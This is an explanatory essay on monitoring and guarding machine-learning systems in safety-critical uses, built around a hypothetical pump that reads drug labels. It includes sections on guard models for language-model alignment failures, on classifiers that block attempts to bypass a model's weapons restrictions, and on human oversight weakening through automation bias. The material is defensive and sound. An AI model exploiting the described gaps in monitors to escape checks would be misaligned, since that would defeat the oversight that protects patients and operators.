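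The pump compares the model's reading with the doctor's order, which catches most misreadings. It misses the error when a nurse picks up the wrong bag and the model misreads it as the ordered drug. This would be extremely rare if the two mistakes were unrelated, but a wrong bag that looks like the right one can mislead both the nurse and the model.

Comparing a model's output with reference data can catch some of the remaining errors. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, which suggests wording for the directions on a prescription. A learned model picks out up to nine components of the directions, such as the verb, and MEDIC compares them with the entry for that drug in a medication catalogue. If the model produces "apply" for a tablet and the catalogue has "take", MEDIC stops without making a suggestion. The catalogue may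 list only a few of the nine components for a given drug, so this check can miss errors in the others.

The pump could similarly check the drug's name, strength and bag size against the hospital's catalogue and reject any combination the hospital doesn't stock. This check would not distinguish morphine from hydromorphone if the hospital stocked both in the same strength and size.

Some outputs of learned models are easy to check. If a language model draws up a staff rota, a short conventional program can confirm that nobody is due in two places at once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it then doesn't matter how the model produced the rota. The same reasoning applies to some engineering designs and computer code, if a trusted tool can test for everything that matters.

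### Monitors that look for warning signs

Where no direct check is possible, engineers can use monitors that detect signs that the model is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these monitors into three kinds.

| What the monitor checks | Example for the label reader | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
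| Operating conditions | Reject photographs taken in very dim light | A written list of permitted conditions, and sensors to measure them |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Reject photographs whose colours differ from those in the training data | The training data, or a good sample of similar data |
| The model's own behaviour | Reject readings with low confidence or unusual internal activity | The model's scores, or access to its internals |

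A confidence check is the simplest of these for a buyer to add. Many models give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the pump could reject any reading whose top score is below 0.95. However, a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 95% of the time, and models can give high scores to wrong answers. The pump could also read several photographs of the same label and reject the result if the answers differ. This would catch a mistake caused by a passing reflection, but not one the model makes every time.

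More ambitious monitors examine what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes one for a system that helps aircraft find the runway. Researchers first identify the internal features that the model uses to make sound predictions. If those features are missing for an image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high. For the pump, such a monitor might reject a drug name that the model produced without detecting any printed letters.

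A buyer of SOUP may be unable to build the better monitors. The vendor may withhold the training data, and a hosted service may return only the drug's name, with no score and no access to the model's internals. The pump maker could still define "familiar" from the photographs in its own tests, but the monitor would then reject some labels that the model had learned to read.

### An unfamiliar input is not necessarily a wrong answer

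Engineers measure a monitor by two rates, which *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) defines as the share of invalid inputs that the monitor misses and the share of valid inputs that it rejects. Which inputs count as invalid is disputed. Many researchers count any input that differs from the training data as invalid, but a product's users need the monitor to reject wrong answers.

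In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far the two definitions differ. They paired two kinds of image classifier with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, giving 54 combinations. Some pictures showed objects that the classifier had no category for. Others were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered to fool the classifier. Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one.

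Even this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also got some familiar pictures wrong. The detector did worse still on altered pictures, and it also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was right on 94% of ordinary pictures and 80% of a brightened set, but a strict detector of unfamiliar pictures would reject the entire brightened set.

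The definition also affects which monitor a buyer would choose. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking for detecting unfamiliar pictures differed from their ranking for detecting errors. The pump's maker should therefore ask a vendor how many misread labels its monitor catches, because a high score for detecting unfamiliar pictures doesn't measure this.

### The runway experiment

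Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor of each kind on a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. They used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. They counted a result as correct only if the model's box closely matched the runway's true position, and by that measure the model was wrong on about 20% of the images.

The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range for a landing. The second measured four properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared activity near the model's output with the activity recorded during correct detections.

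Dario and colleagues report the results as shares of all images. Converted to the usual rates, they are:

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 77% | 20% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar images | 80% | 19% | 19% |
| Model's behaviour | 80% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% | 41% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the model's errors, more than twice as many as any one alone, but largely because they rejected more images. They rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% of all images. The monitor of the model's behaviour was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

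Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors rejected too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. They reach this conclusion even though some of those results came from positions where the system was never meant to operate, so rejecting them was reasonable. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist.

They then added noise, fog, blur and extra brightness to the images. With slight noise, the model was still right about two-thirds of the time, but the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected almost everything. With a medium "frosted glass" blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the same monitor rejected no more images than before. By contrast, the monitor of the model's behaviour missed most errors under the heaviest noise, catching only 6% of them when the model was wrong on 82% of images.

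False alarms matter even more when the model is usually right. Suppose a hospital hangs 1,000 bags a day and its label reader misreads one of them. A monitor that caught 90% of misreadings and rejected only 1% of correct readings would be far better than any in the runway experiment, but it would still raise about ten false alarms a day. Only one alarm in twelve would be real, and nurses might soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

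### Guardrails on language models

Monitors for language models are usually called guardrails, and they check the model's input or output. Many guardrails are language models trained to recognise particular kinds of bad output. They can miss kinds that were not in their training data.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a second detector can help. It measures how far a guard model's internal activity is from its usual pattern:

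d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the guard's activity during a conversation, μ is the average for ordinary conversations, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together. A large d means the conversation is unusual, even if the guard rated it harmless.

The researchers also tried a general-purpose language model as the guard. It did worse than a specially trained one because it occasionally gave harmless conversations very poor ratings. To avoid false alarms, they had to set its threshold so low that it missed many real problems. It was more useful when they asked it how uncertain it was and combined the answer with the trained guard's rating. They concluded that new kinds of failure remain difficult to detect reliably.

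In Britain's AI Airlock programme, the medical-device regulator, the MHRA, works with companies to test how its rules apply to AI. One of the seven products in the programme's second phase was TORTUS, a tool already in use that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Such a tool would go beyond its intended purpose if, for instance, it added a diagnosis that the doctor had never made. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that about 39% of real notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them.

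The July revision, the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, describes the figures more cautiously as "some evidence of possible out-of-scope outputs". They do not show that 39% of the notes were dangerous, but one note in five is still a high rate for a product with its guardrails switched on.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) presents TORTUS's own results. The company tested two guardrails, first on artificial consultations and then on real ones. One, called the Shell, checks for statements the model has made up. The other checks for instructions the user types that would take the model outside its purpose.

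| | Artificial consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Passages outside the intended purpose, without the Shell | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Passages outside the intended purpose, with the Shell | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Effect of the guardrail on users' instructions | Large reduction | Little or none |

The second guardrail made little difference in practice because real users rarely tried to manipulate the product. The MHRA considers the Shell consistently effective, but it removed about 86% of the problem in artificial consultations and only 55% in real ones. A maker that relied on the artificial test would have expected fewer than a quarter as many problems as remained in real use.

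These small percentages add up over a whole note. If a note has 17 passages and problems occur independently, a rate of 2.9% per passage would affect 39% of notes and a rate of 1.3% would affect 20%, the same shares that the MHRA reported. A buyer comparing guardrails should therefore ask for the error rate per finished document as well as per passage.

### When people check less carefully

TORTUS requires the clinician to review every note, and many other AI products rely on a similar check, which can work well. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed details that can matter a great deal to a patient, such as names and drug doses.

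Reviewers find it harder to notice missing information than wrong information. A doctor may correct a wrong dose on sight but overlook an allergy that the patient mentioned and the model left out. Checking also takes time. In one simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

The MHRA warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safety control. In the real consultations, TORTUS achieved a precision score of 0.989, which suggests that only about 1% of what it wrote was unsupported. Participants in the Airlock's workshops thought that users would gradually check such a reliable product less carefully. This was an expert judgement, and the programme did not measure a decline. But it fits automation bias, a well-known pattern in which people either trust an automatic system too much or ignore it.

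A better model can make the whole system less safe if the people checking it come to trust it too much. If a label-reading model misreads 1 label in 1,000, and the nurses who must confirm each reading catch 90% of the mistakes, 1 misreading in every 10,000 labels gets through. If the vendor then halves the model's error rate to 1 in 2,000, but the nurses trust it so much that they catch only half of its mistakes, 1 in every 4,000 gets through, which is two and a half times as many.

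The MHRA suggests watching for signs such as shorter review times and fewer edits. These signs are ambiguous, because users would also make fewer edits if the model had improved. The pump's maker could get clearer evidence from training exercises in which nurses occasionally see a deliberately wrong reading. The share they catch would directly measure how well the check works, though nurses may be more alert in an exercise than on a busy ward.

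Some makers want to reduce human checking on purpose. Participants in the Airlock's workshops discussed whether DeepX AI, a tool that assesses possible skin cancers, could use a preapproved, staged plan to reduce clinicians' confirmation of its results. Such a plan would at least make the reduction visible, so that a regulator could ask for evidence at each stage.

An experienced person can also be confidently wrong. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount, but the pilots associated the smoke with the right engine because of their experience with earlier 737s, and shut that one down. The left engine later failed and 47 people died. A nurse who has seen the label reader succeed hundreds of times might similarly trust it over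 the printed label.

### Judging the action as well as the answer

Industrial firms have begun to use language models to advise chemical plant operators. A model could correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a dangerous action, perhaps because it relied on a faulty flow meter. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

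The language model has to set out its proposal in a standard form, including its evidence and what to do if the action fails. The proposal must then pass five gates:

1. The form is complete and consistent with the plant's safety case.
2. The evidence is valid and up to date.
3. The model has understood the hazard.
4. The plant's procedures allow the action, and the model has the authority to propose it.
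5. A simulation predicts acceptable consequences over a period that the model can't shorten.

A proposal that fails any gate gets no overall score. If scores were averaged, an excellent diagnosis could offset a forbidden action. Misra and colleagues also accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions, so a model that can't identify the fault can still pass by recommending that the operator check a suspect sensor.

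ADMITBench tests advice before anyone uses the system and does not guard a running plant. Its first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues do not present it as evidence that any model is ready for use. The gates also depend on the rules and simulations that engineers write for each plant. In Zabolotnii (2026), *Trust Is Not a Score*, a similar set of gates for AI agents let through 35 of 79 artificial faults because no gate had a detector for them.

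The pump's maker could borrow the idea of valid cautious actions. When a photograph is blurred, "ask the nurse" should count as a correct result, and the maker should not reward a vendor for a model that always guesses. The gates could reject an old photograph or an excessive rate, but they would not solve the central problem with labels, because a clear, recent photograph that the model had misread would still pass.

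### Tasks that no monitor can cover

Many tasks that people give language models, such as giving advice or summarising research, have no fixed definition of a correct answer. A monitor that could judge every answer would need to be about as capable as the model, and would be just as hard to verify. Supporters of "safe AI" can therefore argue that the model itself has to be trustworthy, because its training affects its behaviour in situations that no engineer anticipated.

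Bloomfield and Rushby agree that correct behaviour is hard to specify for open-ended tasks, that many guards will need AI themselves, and that careful training is worthwhile. But they doubt that training can provide strong assurance, because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, and developers can correct the ones they find without learning how many are left. The limits of monitors are a good reason to improve models, but they are not evidence that an improved model is safe enough.

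Learned guards can work fairly well against a narrow, clearly described danger. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers trained to detect requests for help with weapons such as biological agents had cut the success rate of synthetic attempts to bypass its model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. This is a large improvement for a general-purpose assistant, but that failure rate would be far too high for the only safeguard on a pump.

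Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative is to restrict the task until a reliable guard becomes possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus running on its own closed track would not need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. A car could use different emergency systems for motorways and traffic jams, each designed for a small set of conditions. A language model that worked only from documents the user supplies would have fewer opportunities to make things up, though it could still misread the documents.

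Restrictions also make products less useful. Participants at an AI Airlock workshop in February 2026 agreed that disclaimers were not enough and that makers should build in technical guardrails. But the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* also records their concern that strict guardrails could drive patients to general-purpose chatbots with no such limits. This is a serious problem for health-advice apps, whose users can switch to a chatbot in seconds.

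It matters less for the pump, because patients do not choose how the pump identifies a drug. The pump's maker could limit the label reader to the hospital's list of drugs and require a barcode scan for the most dangerous ones. If every bag had a reliable barcode, the pump would not need to read labels.
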